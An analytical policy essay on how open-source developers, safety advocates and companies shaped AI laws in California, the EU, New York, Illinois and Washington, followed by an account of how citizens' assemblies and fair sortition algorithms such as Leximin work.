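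In late June 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, objected to mandatory termination. GitHub explained that people can safely build on one another's code because open-source licences are "perpetual and irrevocable". If a developer could lose permission because of a dispute further up the chain, every project built on that code would be less secure. The coalition also argued that termination was unnecessary, since anyone who modifies and deploys an AI system is already subject to the Act. They preferred the approach of the EU's code on AI transparency, which they said open-source developers could satisfy by telling downstream users about good practice.

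Some free-software advocates rejected this argument. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) accused the coalition of misrepresenting open-source licences to avoid regulation. He writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that campaigns for free software and has long criticised GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. The charity also published a template letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, for supporters to tell legislators that the bill had "no fatal flaws" for open source.

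Kühn mainly argued that the AI systems in wide use are not open source, and that GitHub had not named any that the Act would obstruct. This is a fair criticism of GitHub's post, but it relies on a strict definition of open source, under which all the software in a system must be open. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of an image model under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence, and people who downloaded them have good reason to care whether that permission can end.

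Kühn also argued that the licences can accommodate the rule. Permissive licences, such as MIT, do let a distributor add its own conditions, but a company that adds a termination clause is no longer offering the standard terms that developers rely on. The stricter GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it, and it has a provision for conflicts with outside legal duties. By Kühn's own account, that provision requires everyone in the chain to stop distributing the program, which would make the law and the licence compatible but might leave users without the program.

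WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video evidence, sided with Kühn in wanting legislators to keep mandatory termination, but gave a more practical reason. It argued that once a licensee removes the labels, the original developer's compliance no longer protects anyone, and it saw no other way to stop that licensee.

Under the enacted version, a licensee who receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't report in time, the developer must tell California's attorney general. The state then deals with the offender, so the developer can leave the licence in place.

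On 17 August, WITNESS asked the legislature to preserve termination "as drafted", so the change must have come in the last two weeks of the session. That timing fits a campaign that began in June. The new procedure also resembles the notices the coalition had proposed, though it is stricter.

TechNet also objected to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 16 June, quotes its complaint that the bill made developers police their customers. TechNet asked for licensees to be directly responsible for their own compliance, which is roughly what the final text does. The bill's author had also softened the licensing rules on 9 June, before GitHub's post, by limiting the duty to "identifiable" licensees and specifying that developers need not monitor anyone. The coalition probably helped, but it is impossible to say that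 its letter caused the change, because TechNet asked for much the same thing.

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the strengthened Act among measures to help Californians identify AI-generated material.

Small developers may not feel that they won. The 2024 Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. As Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the labelling duty now applies to anyone who produces a publicly accessible system. A student who publishes a modified image model could face penalties of $5,000 a day. She can direct users to someone else's tool for checking labels, and she must embed labels only as far as is "technically feasible". But the Act also requires labels to be extremely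 hard to remove, and it isn't clear what that means for a model whose users can alter the weights. GitHub's post about the coalition's letter dealt only with the licence problem, which matters to large companies as well, and did not mention the threshold, which had protected small projects in particular.

### The AI Act's exemption

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no exemption for open source. The European Parliament added one in June 2023, but it did not apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The following month, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and two other organisations published a joint paper asking legislators to make the requirements for foundation models proportionate and to take account of open development.

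The final EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A broader exemption applies to finished AI systems under open licences, but it doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses, or systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

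The exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which are the ones safety advocates would most want excluded. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is in this category. Developers of those models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require very large users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence has the second condition, so a company can call its model open source and still not qualify.

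Here too, powerful actors were pushing in the same direction as the joint paper. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models altogether, and Mistral was lobbying against strict ones. The timing is consistent with either the paper or this pressure having influenced the outcome. The nonprofits may deserve more credit for the distinction between open and closed development, since the three governments wanted lighter rules for both.

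### Do exemptions create loopholes?

All these laws started from a similar assumption, that one company makes a product, knows who has it, and can change or withdraw it later. The Cyber Resilience Act's draft was written with a manufacturer in mind, AB 1043 with a provider that has user accounts, and SB 942 with a licensor who could withdraw permission. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would similarly have required developers to be able to shut a model down. An open-source developer often can't do these things, even if they want to comply.

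It doesn't follow that lawmakers should exempt open source. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who teaches at Berkeley, argued against any exemption in a 2023 article for Tech Policy Press. He calls open-source models "unsecured" because people who download them can remove their safety features. Even models far behind the frontier can cause serious harm. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 describes how open-source image models made "nudification" apps cheaper and easier to get, and how schoolboys used such apps to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. The harm to those girls is the same whether or not the developer had control over the app.

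A badly drafted exemption can also protect companies that don't need it. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that AB 1856 exempts distributors of open-source software, and that distributing an open-source application is enough to qualify. Microsoft and Google both do that, so they might try to claim that Windows and Android are exempt, although no court or attorney general has ruled on this. Lawmakers could have avoided the problem by exempting each open-source program and leaving its distributor responsible for everything else.

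Slater's principle that duties should match what each party knows and controls answers much of Harris's objection. Tests before release, like those in the EU's Code of Practice, apply while the developer still has control. After release, the company that turns a model into a nudification app knows what the app is for and controls who can use it. A law can hold that company responsible without requiring the model's developer to supervise everyone who uses the model.

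The principle is weaker where nobody is in control. If an anonymous user strips the labels from an image model and shares the pictures through throwaway accounts, the developer has no identifiable licensee to notify under SB 1000. Rules that depend on what developers know also give them a reason not to look. SB 1000 explicitly does not require them to investigate what licensees do, which is reasonable for small projects but generous to a company with a large legal department.

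How much this matters depends on the harm. Legislators can probably accept that some people will get away with removing hidden labels. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even one person getting around the rules may be too many, and rules about what happens after release are of little use. Harris's case against exemptions is strongest for these models, and the AI Act withholds its model exemption from models it classes as a systemic risk.

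### Who can afford to fix a law?

The groups that won these changes had more of the legal and technical skill that Slater finds scarce among open-source projects. The coalition against licence termination was three companies and Mozilla's corporate arm. Foundations and business associations with directors, boards and members signed the European letter. Even so, Milinkovich called Eclipse "a small organization" that lacked the resources to start preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act before seeing the final text.

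The developers also tended to object late. The European letter came seven months after the Commission's draft, and the campaign over AB 1043 grew quickly only after the governor had signed the bill. They could still get changes because the mistakes were large and affected software that millions of people use. Rules that harm only a few obscure projects are less likely to attract a campaign, so the known cases probably make lawmakers look more responsive than they are.

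Much of the detail of the Cyber Resilience Act will be worked out in technical standards after the law has passed. Aertsen explains that Europe's standards bodies organise participation by country, charge for it, or both. The Commission has asked these bodies to show how they have included the open-source community. Eclipse set up a working group to help, and NLnet Labs became a member to work on the rules for stewards.

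Aertsen doubts that such groups can ever represent everyone. Industries form trade associations, but he doesn't expect open-source developers to do the same. He warns that a policymaker who finds the community neatly organised is probably talking only to the part of it that is an industry.

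## How did the two groups shape the laws on frontier AI?

Open-source developers reacted late to the device-security and age-signal laws, whose drafters seem to have given them little thought. Safety advocates helped to write some of the frontier AI bills, open-source developers objected early, and the companies that would have to comply bargained over the details.

### California's first attempt

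State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. In California, a bill's sponsors promote it and help to develop it. Safety advocates had held one of the seventeen seats at the US Senate's forum on risk two months before the bill was introduced, but in Sacramento they were involved before the bill had a text.

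The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, as well as models with similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, specify the tests it would run, and be able to shut the model down completely. Developers had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. They were exempt from most of these duties if they could show in advance that the model would have no hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

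### What open-source developers objected to

The bill's shutdown duty was the most obvious problem for open-source developers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that developers would have to be able to shut down even downloaded copies of a model, and all models derived from it. Nobody had openly released a model above the bill's threshold at the time, but the alliance feared that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

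The alliance also objected to making developers responsible for modified versions of their models. A developer could not claim the exemption if outside experts could give the model a hazardous capability by fine-tuning it. The alliance argued that hardly any model would qualify, since fine-tuning can add almost any capability. This objection is weaker than the one about shutdown, because a developer can fine-tune its own model before release to test how dangerous it becomes, and safety advocates had good reason to want that test.

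Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, wrote to the bill's authors in a personal capacity in April 2024. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he compared an AI model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm. He expected that if makers were liable for such tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would be able to make them. The comparison works for an ordinary model but is less convincing for a frontier model, which, unlike a word processor, might supply expertise that an attacker lacks.

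In a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) complained that the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause or enable critical harm, but defined this assurance only as something less than full or practical certainty. They also thought the Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models to cover from 2027, and they wanted a broader definition of open source that included models released with some legal or technical restrictions. But they welcomed CalCompute, the bill's plan for public computing power, and thanked Wiener's staff for talking to them.

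Howard asked legislators to regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it, which no amendment could have done without scrapping most of the bill. The AI Alliance preferred the same approach but also proposed changes in case the bill went ahead, including limiting developers' duties to situations where they have control. Wiener could negotiate over those changes.

The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had other complaints, warning that the bill would burden start-ups and drive them out of California. In June, Y Combinator and a group of founders also objected that the perjury clause could send developers to jail, though perjury requires a knowingly false statement. A start-up that kept its weights private would have worried about these problems, but had little reason to care about copies of models on other people's computers.

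### How the bill changed

Wiener made the most important changes in June and August 2024.

| Objection | Amendment | Who sought it | Were the critics satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill could reach small developers as computing got cheaper | June: it covers a new model only if training cost more than $100 million | Start-ups and open-source developers | Partly. Howard opposed regulating model development at all |
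| Developers cannot shut down copies that strangers hold | June: the duty applies only to models in the developer's possession | AI Alliance and other open-source developers | Apparently. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face did not raise it in August |
| The original developer answers for other people's modifications | June: responsibility passes to anyone who fine-tunes with a quarter of the original computing power. August: nobody who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has any duties | Open-source developers | Partly. The original developer still had to consider smaller modifications |
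| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | August: "reasonable care" | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, who wanted a clearer definition | Partly. They had also asked for changes to the bill's basic structure |
| A new agency would have too much power | August: the state drops the Frontier Model Division and gives its main tasks to an existing agency | Anthropic | Mostly |
| The state could punish companies before any harm | August: civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent risk | Anthropic | Mostly |
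| Founders could face prison over a false certificate | August: no penalty of perjury | Y Combinator and start-up founders | No. Leading investors still opposed the bill |

The letter from Mozilla and its partners came too late to have caused the June changes. The AI Alliance is more likely to have helped bring them about, because its statement criticised a version without the $100 million threshold and asked for roughly the limit on shutdown that Wiener adopted.

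It is harder to say who deserves credit for the August amendments to SB 1047. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributed them to "productive conversations with industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders", but he worked for the CAIS Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill with an interest in making it look widely acceptable. Anthropic has the strongest claim, because in July it had asked Wiener to remove the Frontier Model Division and narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of its proposals. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had wanted clearer limits on the division rather than its abolition, and they wrote only a week before the amendments came out.

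Safety advocates also gained from the August changes. The earlier text required developers to send their safety plans and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The new text removed the division and required developers to publish these documents, though they could black out confidential or dangerous details. Auditors would have to follow binding rules and could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

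Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill.

### A volunteer group under the first and last versions

Suppose six volunteers download an open-weight model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $200 million to train. They spend $40,000 on computing power to fine-tune it for a minority language, then publish the result.

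The first version of SB 1047 placed most of the duties on the company that had trained the original model, so the volunteers would probably have had little paperwork. But the AI Alliance read the bill as requiring the company to be able to shut down the volunteers' model too. The company also had to consider what experts might make the original model do through fine-tuning. Its lawyers would probably have advised against publishing the weights, in which case the volunteers could not have downloaded the model.

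Under the last version, the volunteers clearly had no duties, because $40,000 is 0.4% of the $10 million threshold. Calvin explained that a person had to reach the threshold alone, so any millions that earlier groups had spent on the same model would not have counted. The company no longer had to plan for shutting down copies it didn't control.

The company still had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor a lightly modified version posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It could be liable for what a bad actor did with a modified copy if the original had "materially enabled" the harm. The amendments removed the volunteers' own legal risk, but a cautious company might still have kept a very capable model private, leaving them without a frontier model to work on.

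### The veto and the working group

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

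The first of these reasons fits badly with what open-source developers had wanted. The $100 million threshold protected small projects, but it also exposed the bill to the complaint that it covered only expensive models. Newsom's reasoning implied a law that applied to more people. Coverage may not have been his main concern, though, because the frontier law he signed a year later also applies only to very large models. The main difference is that the later law requires much less of their developers.

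Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, partly because of its effect on open-source developers. None of the three came from a safety organisation or an open-source project. Rishi Bommasani, who also helped to draft the EU's code, was one of the group's lead writers.

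The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued its final report in June. It recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and independent checks on companies' claims, but did not endorse a particular bill. The report gave safety advocates support from academics whom opponents could hardly call alarmist, but it moved the discussion away from liability and towards disclosure.

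### SB 53

Wiener used the group's work to develop SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Encode again co-sponsored. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, and must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

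SB 53 gave safety advocates a law with enforceable duties, which they had failed to get in 2024. In return, they accepted a law without SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or audits. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

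In December 2025, Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had also cut back the protections for whistleblowers. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a problem, may not qualify. This is a serious loss because the law relies on companies to describe their own risks, and an employee may be the only person who can show that the description is wrong.

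The law doesn't exempt open-source developers, but few of them need an exemption because volunteer projects don't train models of this size. A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must release the same documents as one that offers its model through a website, and it doesn't have to monitor or shut down copies. The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, so the company doesn't have to guard a model it has published.

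The revenue threshold suits open-source developers better than it suits safety advocates. A young company with rich investors and few sales could train a frontier model and publish its weights without having to write a framework, even though the danger from a published model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

How much SB 53 achieves will also depend on the officials who apply it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and others (2026), argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

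### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it with Alex Bores, the legislator whom Leading the Future later spent millions to keep out of Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions closer to California's.

| | As the legislature passed it | After the changes agreed with Hochul |
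|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
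| Dedicated oversight office | None | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The ban on dangerous releases was the greatest loss for safety advocates, because a company can satisfy a disclosure law by describing a risk accurately and then releasing the model anyway. But the final version improves on California's law in some ways. Companies must report most incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the new office should give New York officials who specialise in the subject. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

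Neither version included an exemption for open models. The original ban would probably have restricted open models most, since their safeguards are easier to remove. Hochul's changes therefore helped companies such as Meta that might want to publish frontier models. Volunteer developers gained little, since few if any would have met the original $100 million threshold.

### Illinois and outside audits

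Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than they would have under the clause California abandoned.

The audit requirement restored something safety advocates had lost in California. An auditor can check whether a company's staff follow its published framework, which readers of the framework can't do. The disadvantage is that a company could release several generations of models between the signing of the law and the company's first audit.

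Illinois's audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, so it doesn't cover volunteer projects. If a large developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can still check how the developer tested the model, but the findings will come too late to affect the copies already published.

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

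### Did bargaining improve these laws or empty them?

Slater argues that open-source developers in recent California debates won changes that preserved openness without abandoning the laws' safety goals. Winshell's articles support a less hopeful view of this bargaining, in which companies negotiated away the strongest parts of SB 53 and left a law that sounds tougher than it is.

Each view fits some of the amendments. Open-source developers needed the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, which removed duties from people who could do little about catastrophic risks, and safety advocates lost almost nothing from it. Legislators also dropped the audits from SB 53 and cut the fines in the RAISE Act, but open-source developers did not need those changes, because the provisions applied to companies with a great deal of money.

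The limit on the shutdown requirement is more debatable. It removed a duty that nobody could carry out after publishing a model's weights. But a safety advocate might answer that this was a reason not to publish the most dangerous models, and that the original clause would have been right to discourage their release. The sponsors accepted the amendment, giving up SB 1047's most direct obstacle to open release and relying instead on tests before release. That seems a reasonable exchange only if the tests are good.

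"Reasonable care" can also be read both ways. Calvin called it the most common standard in existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Critics could conclude that the bill repeated a duty developers already had. However, the bill let the attorney general sue over an imminent risk, and it required audits and published safety plans. Despite its weaker wording, it had real enforcement, which SB 53 largely lacks. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's revenue threshold.

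Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a modest law does more than a strong bill that the governor vetoes. New York copied much of California's approach, and Illinois then added audits, so compromise in one state did not prevent a stronger law in another. It's too early to tell how companies will behave under these laws. Judging by the texts, bargaining made the rules fairer to open-source developers but also easier on large companies, and legislators could have helped open-source developers without easing the rules for large companies.

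### Bargaining in Washington

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered subjects from AI literacy to international standards, but its rules on frontier models mattered most to many developers. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Obernolte could therefore offer her national safety rules in exchange for her support in limiting state regulation.

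The federal proposal they produced in July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows from California. Like the state's SB 53, it excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". The sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that failed, had accepted a similar limit in August 2024.

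Anthropic also drafted a federal bill and circulated it to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. The episode shows why safety advocates shouldn't treat Anthropic as their representative, even when it supports some of the same laws. It also suggests that they can influence the company, though a promise to revise a draft is a small concession.

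By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. The new version is probably better for safety advocates, but it lost the formal backing of Obernolte, the Republican partner who wanted the override.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators tried to negotiate their own bill. The main participants were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported in September that the senators were discussing a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

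According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), US senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. Stan (2026) added in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government stop the release of some models and let a company challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would have overridden state AI laws.

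The senators' proposal went beyond SB 53 in two ways that safety advocates had wanted since 2024. The duty would cover what companies do, not only what they disclose, and officials could act before a model's release. But it might have meant giving up Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline. Whether that trade was worthwhile depended on details the senators had not settled, such as who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

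The talks ran into trouble almost immediately. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

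### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They promised civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

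In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the draft with Trahan's revised bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before each release of an advanced model. They judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

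The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models become more capable. It could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had dealt directly with the pace of development, which is MIRI's main concern, though MIRI wants to halt development rather than limit its pace.

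Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from "experts and safety leaders". He didn't mention open-source developers, who can still respond to the discussion draft and have a better chance of changing it now than after a vote.

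### Would these proposals end open-weight release?

The negotiators had published no text of the Senate proposal when Stan described it in September, so readers cannot tell from the bill how the two groups shaped it. The reported terms would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. All three keep their best models closed. The proposal would therefore have had little effect on open release at first, but the effect could have grown as open-weight models caught up, unless officials kept raising the threshold.

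The FRONTIER Act's July text is more specific, counting "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. A developer who publishes weights under an open licence has authorised people to copy and modify them, so neither publication nor ordinary downloading and fine-tuning should count. The definition may be less clear when a licence permits modification but forbids certain uses, and a user removes the safeguards for one of those uses.

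The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three to stop some open releases. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would do little to stop a model that is already public, so officials would have reason to be stricter before publication. However, Hashim and colleagues don't describe a ban on publishing weights, and a model well below the danger level could presumably pass the government's tests.

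The draft's liability rule may worry developers of open models even more. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a volunteer fine-tunes a published model that then breaks into a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whose model it was. SB 1047's sponsors answered much the same question in 2024 with the $10 million threshold and the test of whether the original model had materially enabled the harm. Without similar limits, a company whose model passed every government test could still decide that the liability risk of publishing its weights was too great.

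## How does a citizens' assembly work, and what part can advocates play in it?

Most members of a citizens' assembly take part because they answered a letter and were chosen by lottery. They have no direct interest in the result, unlike most of the people who shaped the frontier AI laws, who were politicians, company staff, campaigners and developers. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from the nonprofit research institute DemocracyNext, cites a database of 733 assemblies held between 1986 and October 2023, including smaller ones called citizens' juries or panels. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that some have the power to decide policy, but most only advise.

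### From the question to the reply

A public authority commissions the assembly and sets its question. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises the authority to promise a response in advance and to let a separate organisation run the process. An oversight group checks that the assembly is independent. A content group of experts and stakeholders with different views prepares the evidence. According to DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens’ Assembly* (2023), this group should start mapping the subject about three months before the first meeting and list the speakers a month later.

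The organisers then invite between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random, preferably from a full population register, because voter lists leave many people out. They choose the members by a second lottery among those who volunteer, adjusted so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

Few people volunteer for a citizens' assembly. In 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 7,000 letters and received 734 completed questionnaires. Only 177 people, about one in forty of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them.

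The second lottery corrected some of the differences between volunteers and other people. About 44% of those who answered the questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. But organisers can correct only for traits they measure. If people who enjoy technology are more likely to give up two weekends to discuss AI, balancing the group by age and education won't remove that bias.

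Members first learn about the subject by reading an information kit, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long, and hearing from witnesses, whom they can question. They can ask for more witnesses if they think something is missing. Much of the discussion takes place in small groups, where trained facilitators try to give everyone a chance to speak. This matters because men tend to talk more than women, and groups tend to listen less to people from marginalised backgrounds, as Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013) note in *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*.

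The members draft recommendations, revise them several times and vote on each one. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends showing the drafts to the authority and to stakeholders, who can point out unclear passages, but the members decide the final wording. They then present their report to the authority, which should explain what it will do and later publish its progress on the recommendations it accepts.

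A citizens' assembly takes at least four full days, and national ones have often lasted 15 to 25. DemocracyNext says the cost ranges from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

DemocracyNext says a recommendation should have 75–80% support to go into the report. In an assembly of 40, nine to eleven members could therefore block one. This makes it hard for a narrow majority to claim to speak for the public, but an assembly evenly divided over open-weight models might recommend very little.

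### How the lottery treats volunteers fairly

Organisers usually set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women in a group of 40. They also want every volunteer to have the same chance of selection, but the quotas rarely allow it. If graduates are over-represented among the volunteers, each non-graduate must be given a better chance than each graduate. With several quotas at once, people with an unusual combination of traits can have almost no chance.

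For example, suppose eight people volunteer for two places, and the organisers want one woman and one man, one with a degree and one without. Three of the four women have degrees, but only one of the four men does. Ten pairs satisfy the quotas. Nine consist of a woman with a degree and a man without one, and the tenth consists of the one woman without a degree and the one man with a degree.

If the organisers give each of the ten pairs the same chance, the two people in the unusual pair each have a 10% chance of being chosen and everyone else has a 30% chance. If they instead give the unusual pair a 25% chance and divide the remaining 75% evenly among the other nine pairs, each of the eight volunteers has a 25% chance.

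*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents Leximin, an algorithm that does this for real assemblies. Leximin builds a collection of complete groups that each satisfy the quotas and gives each group a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. It then draws one group at random according to these probabilities.

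Earlier algorithms picked members one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to make the quotas harder to meet. They usually found a valid group, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with one of these algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. In one, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal draw would have given each a 6.4% chance. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%.

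Leximin is now widely used, but *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that it draws from only a few possible groups, so some volunteers may be almost certain to serve together and others may never do so. In the example with eight people, the organisers could give everyone a 25% chance of being chosen by using four fixed pairs, but then each volunteer could serve with only one partner.

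De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every group that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is easy to explain to the public, because it gives the same result as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a group fits. Their algorithm does this much faster, and it worked for 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried. But individual volunteers' chances are less equal, as with the 10% and 30% in the example. They also offer a version that keeps those chances as equal as the organisers want and makes the draw as random as possible within that limit.

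Some members drop out after the draw, which can leave the quotas unmet. EPFL drew replacements from the remaining volunteers. Researchers are also working on lotteries that allow for dropouts in advance, as in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025).

### Quotas on opinions

A group can match the population on age, sex and education and still have unusual opinions. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by six House of Commons committees, therefore also balanced its 108 members by how concerned they were about climate change, according to the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*. This made it harder for critics to say that the assembly was full of environmentalists.

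An assembly on open-weight models couldn't easily copy this, because most people have probably never thought about such models. Organisers could ask how people feel about AI in general. In EPFL's survey, 37% were positive, about 30% neutral and 31% negative. A group of 40 in those proportions would have about fifteen positive, twelve neutral and twelve negative members. EPFL used political orientation as a criterion instead.

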